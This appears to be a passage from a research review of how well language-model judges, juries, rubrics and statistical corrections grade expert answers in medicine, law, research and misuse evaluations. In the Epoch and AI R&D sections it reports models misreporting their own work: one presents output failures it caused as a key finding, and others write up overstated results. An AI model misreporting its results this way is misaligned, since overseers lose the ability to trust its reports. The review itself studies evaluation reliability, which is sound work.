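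As in medicine, the direction of error depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked criteria as met 2 to 3 percentage points more often than the experts did, while Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning marked them as met 8 to 11 points less often.

These figures also give every criterion equal weight. PRBench's experts weighted each criterion from −10 to 10, and reserved −8 to −10 for severe errors that make a reply "fundamentally invalid, harmful, or unethical". A judge could miss many of these errors and still have a good average kappa if it graded the many less important criteria well.

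### Legal answers

Lawyers have produced the largest body of comparisons outside medicine. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), three attorneys and three model judges marked 341 rubric items on answers to legal research questions, with the attorneys' majority verdict as the reference standard. The model judges had kappas of 0.708 to 0.726, above the attorneys' baseline of 0.644. The chosen judge, GPT-5.4, did not appear lenient, with a false-positive rate of 5.6% and a false-negative rate of 7.0%.

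The comparison may overstate the judges' performance. *Legal Research Bench* describes the baseline as attorneys' agreement with the majority, but *SoK* (2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, lists it as agreement between one attorney and another. If the survey is right, the judges were measured against a more reliable standard than the attorneys were, because a majority of three evens out some individual errors. The judges' advantage also disappeared when an answer had to meet every criterion to pass. On that score, GPT-5.4 had a kappa of 0.710 and the attorneys had 0.735.

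*SoK* also lists less favourable results. On practical tasks in Chinese law, one judge's correlation with experts ranged from 0.72 to 0.86 depending on the type of task, while the correlation between experts was 0.84 to 0.88. On Korean bar exam essays, correlation with attorneys' scores was about 0.8 overall but 0.7 on the hard questions.

As in medicine, a written rule makes a large difference to how closely graders agree. Akarajaradwong (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, gave three Thai bar examiners and 26 models the same 15 exam answers, along with the official grading regulation and a model answer. The regulation settled how to mark ten of the answers, and all 29 graders gave those similar scores. On the other five, one examiner read the requirements differently from the other two. Twenty-two of the 26 models scored in or near the majority's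 range, and none consistently matched the minority reading.

The models came from many developers and still leaned the same way on those five answers, so a bigger panel of models would probably have leaned that way too. Their agreement is therefore not strong evidence that the majority was right. Akarajaradwong points out that choosing whichever judge agrees best with a human panel builds this preference into the benchmark. If the minority examiner was the only one to notice a real flaw, the selected judge would be one that misses it.

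Some benchmarks use agreement between models as the main check on their grading. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), four model judges graded answers to exams for Brazilian magistrates and ranked the systems almost identically, with a concordance of 0.984 out of 1. *Magis-Bench* treats this as a sign that the judges were responding to real differences in quality. That may be true, but judges that all reward the same irrelevant feature would also produce similar rankings, and the concordance figure doesn't include any human graders, who could reveal such a shared bias.

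An AI judge's reliability can also depend on whether a person or a model wrote the answer. *BenGER* (2026) tested graders on solutions to problems in German law. When human reviewers graded the same solution without knowing its author, their highest and lowest scores differed by 23.9 points on average. The average score from the AI judge, GPT-5.4-mini, was within 0.01 points of theirs. A stricter test of whether the judge could replace a reviewer compared how closely each matched the expert who had created the problem. The judge passed on solutions written by people but failed completely on solutions written by models. This result is tentative because there were only five reviewers, but it's a reason not to validate a judge on students' essays and then use it to grade chatbots' answers.

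Giving graders the right answer helps both people and models, though not always. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of its authors graded answers about statutes using the official answer and the relevant legal texts, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88. The paper reports that having these materials made reliable grading possible without specialist legal training. The model judge agreed with the human verdict on 88.3% of answers and was rather strict. It caught about 97% of the answers that people marked incorrect, but it also wrongly failed about 15% of the correct ones, for example because they were less specific than the official answer.

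GPT-4o did much worse in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), despite having similar help. Several models took the written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which rules on disputes over public contracts. GPT-4o graded their answers using the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, yet gave high marks to work in which the official examiners found many legal and logical weaknesses. GPT-4o is an old model, which may partly explain the result. The tasks also differed, since answers about statutes could largely be checked against an official text, while the Polish examiners had to judge whether a long argument was coherent.

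### Research without an answer key

Experts often disagree about open-ended scientific work, so a judge can easily appear as good as an expert. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts chose the better report in each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other only 58%.

If each expert independently chose the more popular report 70% of the time, two experts would agree on 58% of comparisons (0.7² + 0.3²). A judge that always chose the more popular report would match an individual expert 70% of the time. GPT-5.5's 68% was therefore about as high as any judge could score, but the experts themselves only weakly preferred one report to the other. With only ten pairs, the confidence interval for the 68% ran from 54% to 80%.

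In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five domain experts re-labelled a sample of the model judges' decisions without seeing the judges' labels. Agreement between judge and expert fell within the range found between pairs of experts. This supports the scores, but the standard is low, since a judge can meet it by matching the level of agreement between the two experts who agreed least.

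*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which evaluates how models plan experiments, includes a more informative check. Two experts scored 60 of the models' reasoning records from 0 to 2, and their scores correlated at 0.596. The paper also reports the experts' scores for records on which two model judges had both given an extreme score. For predictive reasoning, one of the two skills assessed, the experts gave averages of 1.82 and 1.94 to the 17 records with top marks from both judges, and 0.33 and 0.00 to the three records with zeros from both. The judges' extreme scores were therefore mostly right for that skill. For the other skill, experiment design, no record received zeros from both judges, so the check doesn't show whether they can recognise a clear failure there.

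Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, instead graded models' work by hand. In a first round in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had one attempt per task, without human help and with roughly the information a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leading models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, still count that as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

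In one of the mistakes, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A researcher who has run such experiments would suspect the limit at once, but a grader who reads only the conclusion has no reason to doubt it.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November on six models, including newer versions of the two leaders. None met the standard expected of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

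Epoch's people decided what counted as good work, and they may favour Epoch's own style, just as clinicians in Rwanda favoured other clinicians' answers. But that preference wouldn't explain errors such as the misread experiment.

### Where a machine can check the answer

Some fields need little of this judgement. If a model writes a program to sort a list, a grader can run it on a thousand lists and check the output. In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof written in its formal language only if every step follows. A person who couldn't find or follow the proof can still rely on the result. Wang and colleagues compare such tasks to Sudoku, where solving a puzzle may take an expert hours but checking the solution only requires knowing the rules.

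A machine check shifts the need for expertise from judging each answer to setting up the check. Someone must make sure that the formal statement in Lean means the same as the original problem. Tests for a program cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test. A login page could pass every test of whether the right password works and still store passwords where anyone can read them. This is a harm of omission in software, and a grader has to know about the danger before writing a test for it. Once the test exists, though, it gives the same result every time, regardless of how well the answer is written.

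Good writing can't change a measured result, which is useful when models describe their own work. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they hadn't seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The models' write-ups overstated the results. A grader with only the write-ups could have believed them, but the measured improvement was hard to dispute.

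Medicine, law and most advice have no equivalent machine check. Nobody can test the reply about the feverish baby by running it, and a contract clause may prove defective only years later in court. Even within Epoch's tasks, models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on designing informative experiments. Scores from fields with machine checks may therefore be a poor guide to how well models perform, or grade, in fields where checking depends on people.

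### Misuse risk

A grader without expertise can miss harm in a medical answer but overestimate it when judging whether an answer could help a malicious person. A medical answer that sounds right but is wrong puts the patient at risk. Instructions for causing harm that sound right but don't work are much less dangerous than ones that do. A grader who can't tell whether they would work is likely to believe confident, detailed writing and rate both kinds as dangerous.

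The study by Shekar and colleagues shows how large the reversal could be. Its lay participants accepted 95% of GPT-3's accurate medical answers and 87% of its inaccurate ones. If lay graders were just as trusting about 1,000 answers to requests for dangerous help, of which 100 would work, and flagged every answer they believed, they would flag 95 of the answers that would work and 783 of the 900 that wouldn't.

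| | Medical advice | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are harmful | Inaccurate ones | Workable ones |
| Answers that the grader flags | Those that seem wrong | Those that seem right |
| Sensitivity | 13% | 95% |
| Specificity | 95% | 13% |

The graders would flag 95 of the 100 workable answers, but also 783 of the 900 that wouldn't work, so only about one flag in nine would be correct. These numbers are illustrative, since Shekar and colleagues asked about ordinary health questions, and people may be more sceptical of instructions for an attack. But graders would still wrongly flag unworkable answers if they mistook fluency for competence, as lay graders have done in several fields.

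False alarms don't hurt anyone directly, but a developer who believes them may withhold a harmless model or train it to refuse legitimate scientific questions. The greater danger is that the developer could miss the point at which a model becomes capable of serious harm, because the share of flagged answers would barely rise. In this example, the grader would flag 87% of answers from a model whose instructions never worked and 95% from a model whose instructions always worked.

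Lay graders can also miss real risks. An answer may contain nothing alarming and still supply the one piece of technical knowledge that a capable attacker lacked. Recognising this takes a specialist in the relevant science or in security, who knows which steps are difficult, which gaps a determined person could fill, and how much the answer adds to what is already public.

Computer security is partly an exception, because evaluators can test whether an attack on software works by running it in an isolated system, and a convincing explanation gets no credit if the attack fails. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 100% on one such test, ExploitBench. But OpenAI notes that this is the highest possible score, so the test can no longer distinguish this model from a more dangerous one. The score also doesn't measure how much damage a working attack would do outside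 the test, which depends on who uses the software and how quickly they can repair it.

For biological and chemical risks, evaluators can't safely test whether instructions work by carrying them out. They have to rely on specialists, either to grade the answers or to write criteria for a model judge to apply. Validating that judge on only dangerous answers and polite refusals would be too easy a test, because a judge that flags anything technical would get a perfect score. The sample also needs answers that specialists consider fluent and detailed but useless, since a judge without their expertise is most likely to get those wrong.

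## Rubrics, reference answers, juries and trained judges

Model judges have come closest to experts when someone gave them detailed criteria, relevant documents or the right answer. A developer can provide this help by preparing a rubric or a reference answer for every question. Developers can also combine several judges into a jury, or train a judge on answers that experts have graded.

### Rubrics

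With a rubric, experts decide in advance what the answer to each question should contain and avoid, and the judge only checks each item. HealthBench's physicians gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. The model grader reads the conversation, the reply and a single criterion, and marks the criterion as met or not met. Criteria with negative points describe faults, so "met" means the reply has the fault. In two examples from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), a reply earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. The score is the total for all the criteria met, divided by the highest possible total.

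Suppose physicians had written a rubric for the question about the feverish seven-week-old. The table shows the scores that the original reply and three altered versions of it would receive.

| Criterion | Points | Original reply | Adds "see a doctor if it lasts three days" | Adds "go to hospital now" | Adds "go to hospital now" and a paracetamol dose 100 times too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
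| Tells the parent to get emergency care because of the baby's age | +10 | | | met | met |
| Explains how to check for dehydration | +5 | met | met | met | met |
| Suggests ways to keep the baby comfortable | +3 | met | met | met | met |
| Uses plain language | +2 | met | met | met | met |
| Advises waiting before seeking care | −8 | | met | | |
| Score | | 10/20 = 0.50 | 2/20 = 0.10 | 20/20 = 1.00 | 20/20 = 1.00 |

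The first criterion states the rule about young babies, so the judge no longer has to recall it or notice unprompted that a reply omits it. But the original reply still scores 0.50 despite a potentially fatal omission, and an average over many questions would hide this. The last version gets full marks for advice that could kill the baby, because no criterion mentions doses.

### How well models apply the criteria

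Two later papers checked model graders against HealthBench's physicians and reached opposite results. Agreement here is macro-F1.

| Test | Model graders with physicians | Physicians with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Agnoli and colleagues, GPT-4.1 on 3,000 HealthBench verdicts | 0.707 | 0.681 |
| *JHealthBench-L*, English check on 52 conversations | 0.667 to 0.674 | 0.728 |
| *JHealthBench-L*, nine graders on the Japanese version | 0.795 to 0.851 | 0.756 |

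The second and third rows come from *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), which adapted 79 HealthBench conversations and their rubrics to Japanese medicine. The English check was a side test with only 852 physician labels. All the figures in the first two rows correspond to kappas between about 0.33 and 0.46, so the models are slightly ahead of or slightly behind physicians who agree only moderately with each other.

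The Japanese result overstates how well the models did relative to physicians. Hisada and colleagues compared the models with a final set of labels, for which physicians had settled their disagreements, but compared the physicians with each other. Against the same final labels, the two physicians assigned to each case scored 0.858 and 0.898, higher than any model. However, this comparison favors the physicians, because their own verdicts helped form the labels.

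All nine graders were stricter than the physicians on average, scoring replies 0.05 to 0.22 lower on a scale where 1 is full marks. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, had the highest agreement (0.851) when run without extended reasoning, practically tied with Claude Opus 5.5 (0.850). Turning on Qwen's reasoning lowered its agreement to between 0.820 and 0.825.

A judge's ability seems to matter less when the criteria are specific. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, had three models of different strengths grade 490 pairs of medical answers, with one correct and one false answer in each pair. With a single generic rubric, the stronger graders were much better at scoring the correct answer higher. The gap narrowed when the rubrics listed the facts expected for each question.

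### Mistakes in the rubric

A judge that applies a rubric faithfully will reproduce the rubric's mistakes. In one HealthBench conversation, a breastfeeding woman who takes sertraline for postpartum depression feels groggy. The rubric awards 7 points for suggesting that she split or skip a dose if fatigue builds up, and deducts 10 for recommending such a change without telling her to ask her psychiatrist first. A reply could therefore gain 7 points and lose 10 for the same sentence. In an emergency case, the rubric deducts 8 points for telling the caller to follow the dispatcher's instructions and stay on the line, which a good reply should do.

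Physicians reviewing the Japanese version flagged 67 items, and about a third of the problems came from HealthBench itself. Some criteria contradicted each other because HealthBench had merged criteria from several physicians without reconciling them. As with IatroBench, agreement between the model grader and physicians wouldn't reveal these mistakes.

Rubrics also depend on where their authors practise. In one conversation about chest pain, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly told the Japanese user to call 119 for an ambulance. Its reply scored 0.51 under a directly translated rubric, which still required Brazilian emergency numbers, and 0.84 under a rubric adapted for Japan. None of the 54 replies from 18 models met the translated criterion for calling an ambulance, but 48 met the adapted one. The ranking of the models changed little, so a developer who looked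 only at the ranking would have missed the problem.

Adapting the rubrics took less work than writing them from scratch because GPT-5.5 drafted the changes, but Hisada and colleagues still set aside an hour of physicians' time per conversation to check and correct the drafts. That much review is practical for a fixed benchmark, but not for millions of new user questions.

### Harms the authors did not foresee

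An answer with the wrong paracetamol dose can get full marks if the rubric has no criterion about the dose. Farrow and colleagues tested how often this happens with medical rubrics. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 model to 500 HealthBench questions and had another model insert one error at a time, leaving the rest of the answer unchanged. The errors were of 13 types, including wrong doses, missed contraindications and advice to wait when the patient needs urgent care. The same grader then scored the original and altered answers with the question's own rubric.

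The most common result was a tie. If a tie counts as half a success, the original answer beat the altered one in 59.9% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Results were close to chance on HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark that averages about two criteria per question instead of eleven. The original scored higher on the rubric in most pairs for only three of the 13 error types.

Some ties were reasonable, because not every inserted error was dangerous. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, assessed 117 of the pairs, and in about 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. However, they agreed strongly that wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds could change the diagnosis or treatment, and these were among the errors the rubrics detected worst. The rubrics did better on wrong treatments and missed emergencies, which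 the rubric writers could more easily anticipate.

Adding criteria helps only with errors that someone has anticipated. When Farrow and colleagues wrote a criterion for each type of error, the grader caught 90.6% of the fabricated evidence and 61.8% of the wrong treatments. It also marked real studies as fabricated, especially those published after its training data ended.

Agnoli and colleagues graded Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, on HealthBench questions. Where the rubric named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the Overviews contained it. That figure leaves out any harmful claim that the physicians who wrote the rubrics hadn't listed, which limits what a rubric can show about how often a system gives harmful advice.

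### Reference answers

A reference answer is a correct answer, usually written by an expert, that the judge compares with the one it is grading. Without one, judges tend to be generous. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on general questions, including three models trained specifically for grading, and found that the ratings clustered near the top of the scale and varied from one run to the next.

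The problem is worst when the judge doesn't know the answer. *No Free Labels* (2025) tested judges on questions that included 160 in business and finance, with reference answers written by human experts. Judges agreed with people much less on questions they couldn't answer themselves, but giving them a correct reference answer restored much of the lost agreement.

References work best when there is only one right answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) found that a reference helped judges on questions with a single answer but not on news summaries, where many different summaries are acceptable. On the summaries, a judge with only a reference summary had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, where 0.5 is chance) of 0.552, compared with 0.565 for a judge with neither a reference nor the article.

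A larger share of the judge's complaints pointed to real errors when it saw the article, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of this gain. This is probably because two good summaries can select different facts, and the judge mistakes the difference for an error.

Medical advice has features of both tasks. Every acceptable reply about the feverish baby must tell the parent to go to hospital, but it can leave out the advice about light clothing. A judge using a reference answer would probably notice if a reply left out the referral, but it might also object if the reply left out the clothing tip. A rubric avoids this by separating what is required from what is helpful but optional.

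A reference answer can also be wrong. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, panels of two specialists reviewed 300 cases from a Johannesburg hospital, and their agreed diagnoses served as the reference. The study's two most senior panels then re-examined the 20 cases in which the models' shared diagnosis differed most from the specialists'. Their verdicts suggest that the models had done better than the first panels on these cases. A judge using the first panels' diagnoses would have marked some correct answers as wrong. Because these 20 cases were selected for extreme disagreement, they don't show how often the reference was wrong overall.

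### Source documents and web searches

A developer can give the judge the material that the answer should be based on, instead of an ideal answer. Kumar and colleagues describe a chatbot that retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then told the user that the passages did not allow an estimate. A judge that read only the answer found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When it was also given the passages, the same judge pointed out that one of them included a price per square foot.

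A more expensive judge didn't make up for missing source documents. Across three judges whose prices differed at least tenfold, balanced accuracy on a collection of factual claims was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. In another test, the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the judge's ability to find errors. However, a plausible but wrong document of the same length raised false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9.

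When a patient asks a question, there is usually no source document, so the judge has to search for one. Farrow and colleagues tried this on 380 pairs in which the original and altered answers had received the same rubric score. Their tool split each answer into claims, searched the web for each one and checked whether the results supported it. It picked out the inserted error as a claim in 88.7% of cases and labelled 87.5% of those claims unsupported, so it caught about 78% of the errors the rubrics had missed.

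But the tool also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of these may have been mistakes by o3, since nobody had verified the originals, but a developer would need experts to check them. The test also excluded omissions, because the tool has no claim to look up when something is missing. A search could expose the wrong paracetamol dose, but not the missing referral in the original fever reply.

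### Juries

A jury combines several judges' verdicts by majority vote or by averaging their scores. As with lay graders, this helps only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. If three judges each miss 10% of harmful answers independently, a majority vote misses about 3%, but if they all miss the same answers, the vote still misses 10%.

The most favourable evidence comes from *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026), which used the Johannesburg cases. Each model in the jury (Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3) scored diagnoses from 1 to 5 on four qualities, using the specialist panel's diagnosis as a reference, and the jury's score was the average. One human panel scored 330 diagnoses, and a second re-scored 30 of them with the same information. The table shows how well the jury and the second panel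 each agreed with the first panel.

| Quality scored | Rank correlation: jury | Rank correlation: second panel | Weighted kappa: jury | Weighted kappa: second panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| List of alternative diagnoses | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Clinical reasoning | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Patient safety | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The jury's rankings of the diagnoses matched the first panel's much more closely than the second panel's did. The jury's advantage is smaller on weighted kappa, and nearly disappears for safety, because the jury scored about a point lower than the first panel on average. With only 30 diagnoses, the second panel's results are also imprecise. Its rank correlation for safety could be anywhere from about −0.09 to 0.59.

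Unlike some of the judges described earlier, the jurors showed no clear preference for diagnoses by models from their own developers. The largest difference was 0.041 points on the five-point scale, which is consistent with no difference.

Combining the three models into a jury did little to prevent the most dangerous errors. Rouillard and colleagues counted an error as severe when the first panel had given a diagnosis a safety score of 1 or 2 and another grader scored it at least three points higher. The severe error rate was 7.4% for Gemini, 5.3% for Claude, 3.2% for o3 and 4.2% for the jury, so o3 alone did slightly better than the jury.

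The published percentages are consistent with about 95 risky diagnoses. On five of these, at least two of the three models made a severe error. If the models had erred independently, this would have happened less than once on average. The second human panel's error rate was 16.7%, but this appears to be two errors out of 12, a sample too small to establish that the jury is safer than physicians.

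One of these errors involved a stroke in a young patient. The first panel considered the proposed treatment risky because of the patient's age, but the jury's prompt didn't include the age, so adding more models to the jury couldn't have fixed the error. In another case, the panel mistakenly marked a diagnosis down for leaving out tuberculosis, which was on the list.

Models also make the same mistakes when they apply rubrics. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 92 HealthBench verdicts that another automated grader had got wrong. Three language models repeated the mistake in 55.8% of their verdicts on these items, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. Some of these repeated mistakes may be correct verdicts marked wrong because of faulty labels, since physicians often disagree about HealthBench criteria.

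Across the datasets in the same paper, the three models' combined verdict never beat the best single judge, and on one dataset it was 12.8 points less accurate. The comparison somewhat favors the single judge, because the best one was known only after all of them had graded the same items. A developer who doesn't know which judge is best may still prefer a jury to picking one at random. But in Rwanda combining judges brought only a small improvement, and in the tests by Fox and colleagues voting didn't make omissions detectable.

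A jury may be more useful for finding answers that need an expert's attention. Based on the error rates in Johannesburg, all three models appear to have made the same severe error on only two of the eight diagnoses where any of them made one. On the other six, at least one model gave a lower safety score, which averaging could hide. Sending diagnoses with widely differing scores to a physician might have caught some of these six, but not the two that all three models got wrong.

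### Trained judges

Rubrics, references and juries leave the judge model unchanged, whereas training adjusts its weights until its verdicts match a large set of graded examples. This can make a small, cheap model very good at a narrow task. Kumar and colleagues built a checker around a small model that only decides whether a statement follows from a text. Given the source, the checker found 92.7% of the errors in a set of answers, compared with 91.5% for a language-model judge, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But on summaries that paraphrased their source, its balanced accuracy fell to 0.522, barely better than chance.

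Agnoli and colleagues used a trained judge, HallOumi, to check whether the web pages cited in Google's AI Overviews supported the Overviews' statements. On a sample of 100 statements, HallOumi agreed with human coders 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.61. It was stricter than the coders, who found support in 16 of the 19 cases where they disagreed with it. HallOumi and the coders both judged unsupported an Overview's advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages gave.

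However, the share of an Overview's statements that its sources supported was unrelated to how accurate the Overview was by the physicians' rubrics. This can happen because a statement may match a page that is wrong, and a true statement may have a bad citation. Even if HallOumi checked support perfectly, it would therefore be a poor guide to which Overviews were dangerous.

Training a judge to rate harm directly would require many dangerous answers labeled by experts, and collecting these is expensive. Rouillard and colleagues considered their 330 scored diagnoses too few to train on. Nearly a third of the diagnoses they used to count severe errors were risky, but if only 5% of a chatbot's answers were harmful, 330 answers would include about 16 harmful ones. Training a judge to grade answers in general may not be a substitute. In the study by Diekmann and colleagues, Prometheus 2, a model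 built for grading, rated harm no more accurately than the general-purpose Llama 3 70B.

A trained judge would also learn any blind spots in its labels. For example, a judge trained on IatroBench's physician scores would learn the cap that the benchmark's rubric puts on omission harm, and that cap would be harder to find in the model's weights than in a written rubric.

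## Correcting a judge's scores with a small sample of expert labels

A developer can also leave the judge unchanged and correct the harm rate calculated from its verdicts. Experts grade a small random sample of the answers the judge graded, and the developer uses their disagreements with the judge to estimate the error in the overall rate.

### Working back from the flagged rate

Suppose a judge flags 10% of a chatbot's answers. Some of the flags are false alarms, and some harmful answers have no flag, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 10%. Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests, and Rogan and Gladen published a correction for it in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it by splitting the flags into correct ones and false alarms:

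flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95, the true rate is 0.05 / 0.55, or 9.1%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 91 are harmful. The judge correctly flags 55 of them, misses 36 and wrongly flags 45 harmless answers, so the two kinds of error nearly cancel out in the total.

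If the specificity is 0.92 instead of 0.95, the estimated true rate falls from 9.1% to 3.8% (0.02 / 0.52). Lowering the sensitivity by the same three points, from 0.60 to 0.57, would only raise the estimate from 9.1% to 9.6%. When nearly all the answers are harmless, a small change in how often the judge wrongly flags them adds or removes many flags.

A judge's specificity can be low for reasons unrelated to danger. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), a paper on AI-written clinical notes, warns that a poorly prompted judge will flag sound medical inferences as fabrications because the source doesn't state them outright. The AI that wrote the notes then seems to make more errors than it does.

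A judge that misses a lot of harm can therefore still overstate how common harm is. The judge in the example misses 40% of harmful answers, but it flags more answers than are actually harmful whenever the true rate is below about 11%. The judge that Collaco and colleagues tested flagged about as many responses as the physicians did, for a chatbot that was wrong 28% of the time. If the chatbot were wrong 3% of the time, a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag about 8% of its responses.

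Estimating specificity from too few cases can make the correction almost useless. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The researchers took the test's specificity from a validation study in which 31 of 32 women without HIV tested negative. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If the one false positive had tested negative, the estimate would have been 5.7%, and with one more false positive it would have fallen below zero.

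Larger samples reduce the uncertainty slowly. If experts label 200 answers harmless and the judge passes 190 of them, its specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 97%. If the judge flags 10% of all answers and has a sensitivity of 60%, the true harm rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 13%.

An estimate below zero means that the judge flagged fewer answers than its false-alarm rate alone would predict. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a model to find similar items in reviews of scientific papers, sets such estimates to zero. The model had wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so any flagged rate below 3.2% gave an estimate of zero. A developer who sets a negative harm estimate to zero should also report the upper end of the interval, because zero alone would look like proof of safety.

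*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts the correction to model judges, with a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. In the paper's simulations, the corrected 95% interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while an interval around the uncorrected score almost never did.

Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether the harm rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts the limit into the share of answers the judge would flag if the harm rate were exactly at that limit. For a limit of 2% and the judge in the first example, that share is 5% + 0.55 × 2%, or 6.1%. The chatbot passes if the judge flags clearly less than 6.1% of its answers, after allowing for uncertainty in both the flagged rate and the judge's error rates.

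### Adding the average gap

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not require estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It starts from the judge's harm rate over all the answers and adds the average gap between experts and judge on the answers that both have graded:

estimate = judge's rate on all answers + (experts' rate − judge's rate) on the doubly graded answers

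Suppose the judge calls 6% of 10,000 answers harmful. Experts grade a random 500 of these and find 8% harmful, where the judge found 5.5%. Adding this gap of 2.5 percentage points to the judge's 6% gives an estimate of 8.5% for all 10,000. This is slightly above the experts' 8% because the judge's lower rate on the 500 answers suggests that they happened to be a little safer than the rest.

The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, provided the experts' sample is random. But a bad judge makes it less precise, and it can be less precise than an estimate from the expert labels alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the variance, which depends mainly on how much the gap between the judge's score and the expert's label varies from one answer to the next. When harm is rare, the formula implies a rule of thumb that the method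 is more precise than expert labels alone only if the judge makes fewer errors, counting both misses and false alarms, than there are harmful answers. The judge in the opening section's example agreed with physicians on 94% of 1,000 answers, but it made 60 errors and only 50 answers were harmful, so using it this way would make the estimate less precise than using the physicians' labels alone.

A refinement called PPI++ avoids most of this risk by giving the judge less weight when it predicts the experts' labels poorly:

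estimate = experts' rate + weight × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the doubly graded answers)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 gives the experts' own rate. The table shows approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for the example with 10,000 answers. The three judges flag the same number of answers but catch different shares of the harmful ones.

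| Share of harmful answers caught | Expert labels alone | Original method | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | ±2.4 | ±1.8 | ±1.7 |
| 40% | ±2.4 | ±2.4 | ±2.1 |
| 20% | ±2.4 | ±2.8 | ±2.3 |

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lists eight works since 2024 that apply these ideas to AI evaluation. Chen and colleagues compared several corrections on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbot replies. They used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges, along with a random tenth of the human votes, to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with the original method and 0.76 to 0.96 with the Rogan–Gladen correction. Intervals based on the judges' raw verdicts were much narrower, but for some combinations of judge and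 model they never contained the true value.

PPI++ was the best correction, but the judges' scores don't seem to have improved its estimates. A tenth of the votes came to 41 to 49 per comparison, and the usual formula for a proportion gives an interval about 0.25 wide from those votes alone. The judges predicted people's choices only moderately better than chance, so they had little information to add.

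### How many expert labels a judge saves

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) uses a closely related method to calculate how many expert reviews a study needs. The answer depends on R², the squared correlation between the judge's ratings and the experts'. If R² is 0.70, 65 expert ratings and 2,000 judge ratings give as precise an average as 200 expert ratings alone. More judge ratings would barely help, because matching that precision always takes at least 200 × (1 − R²), or 60, expert ratings.

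Kim chose these numbers for illustration, but some medical judges are this good. The error counts from Collaco and colleagues imply an R² of about 0.70 between their judge and the physicians. If only 3% of the chatbot's responses had been incorrect, R² would have been about 0.29, and the same precision would have taken at least 142 expert ratings. For the judge in the opening section's example, R² is 0.14, and the minimum is 173. A judge therefore tends to save the least expert time when harm is rare, which is also when experts need to read the most answers to find a harmful one.

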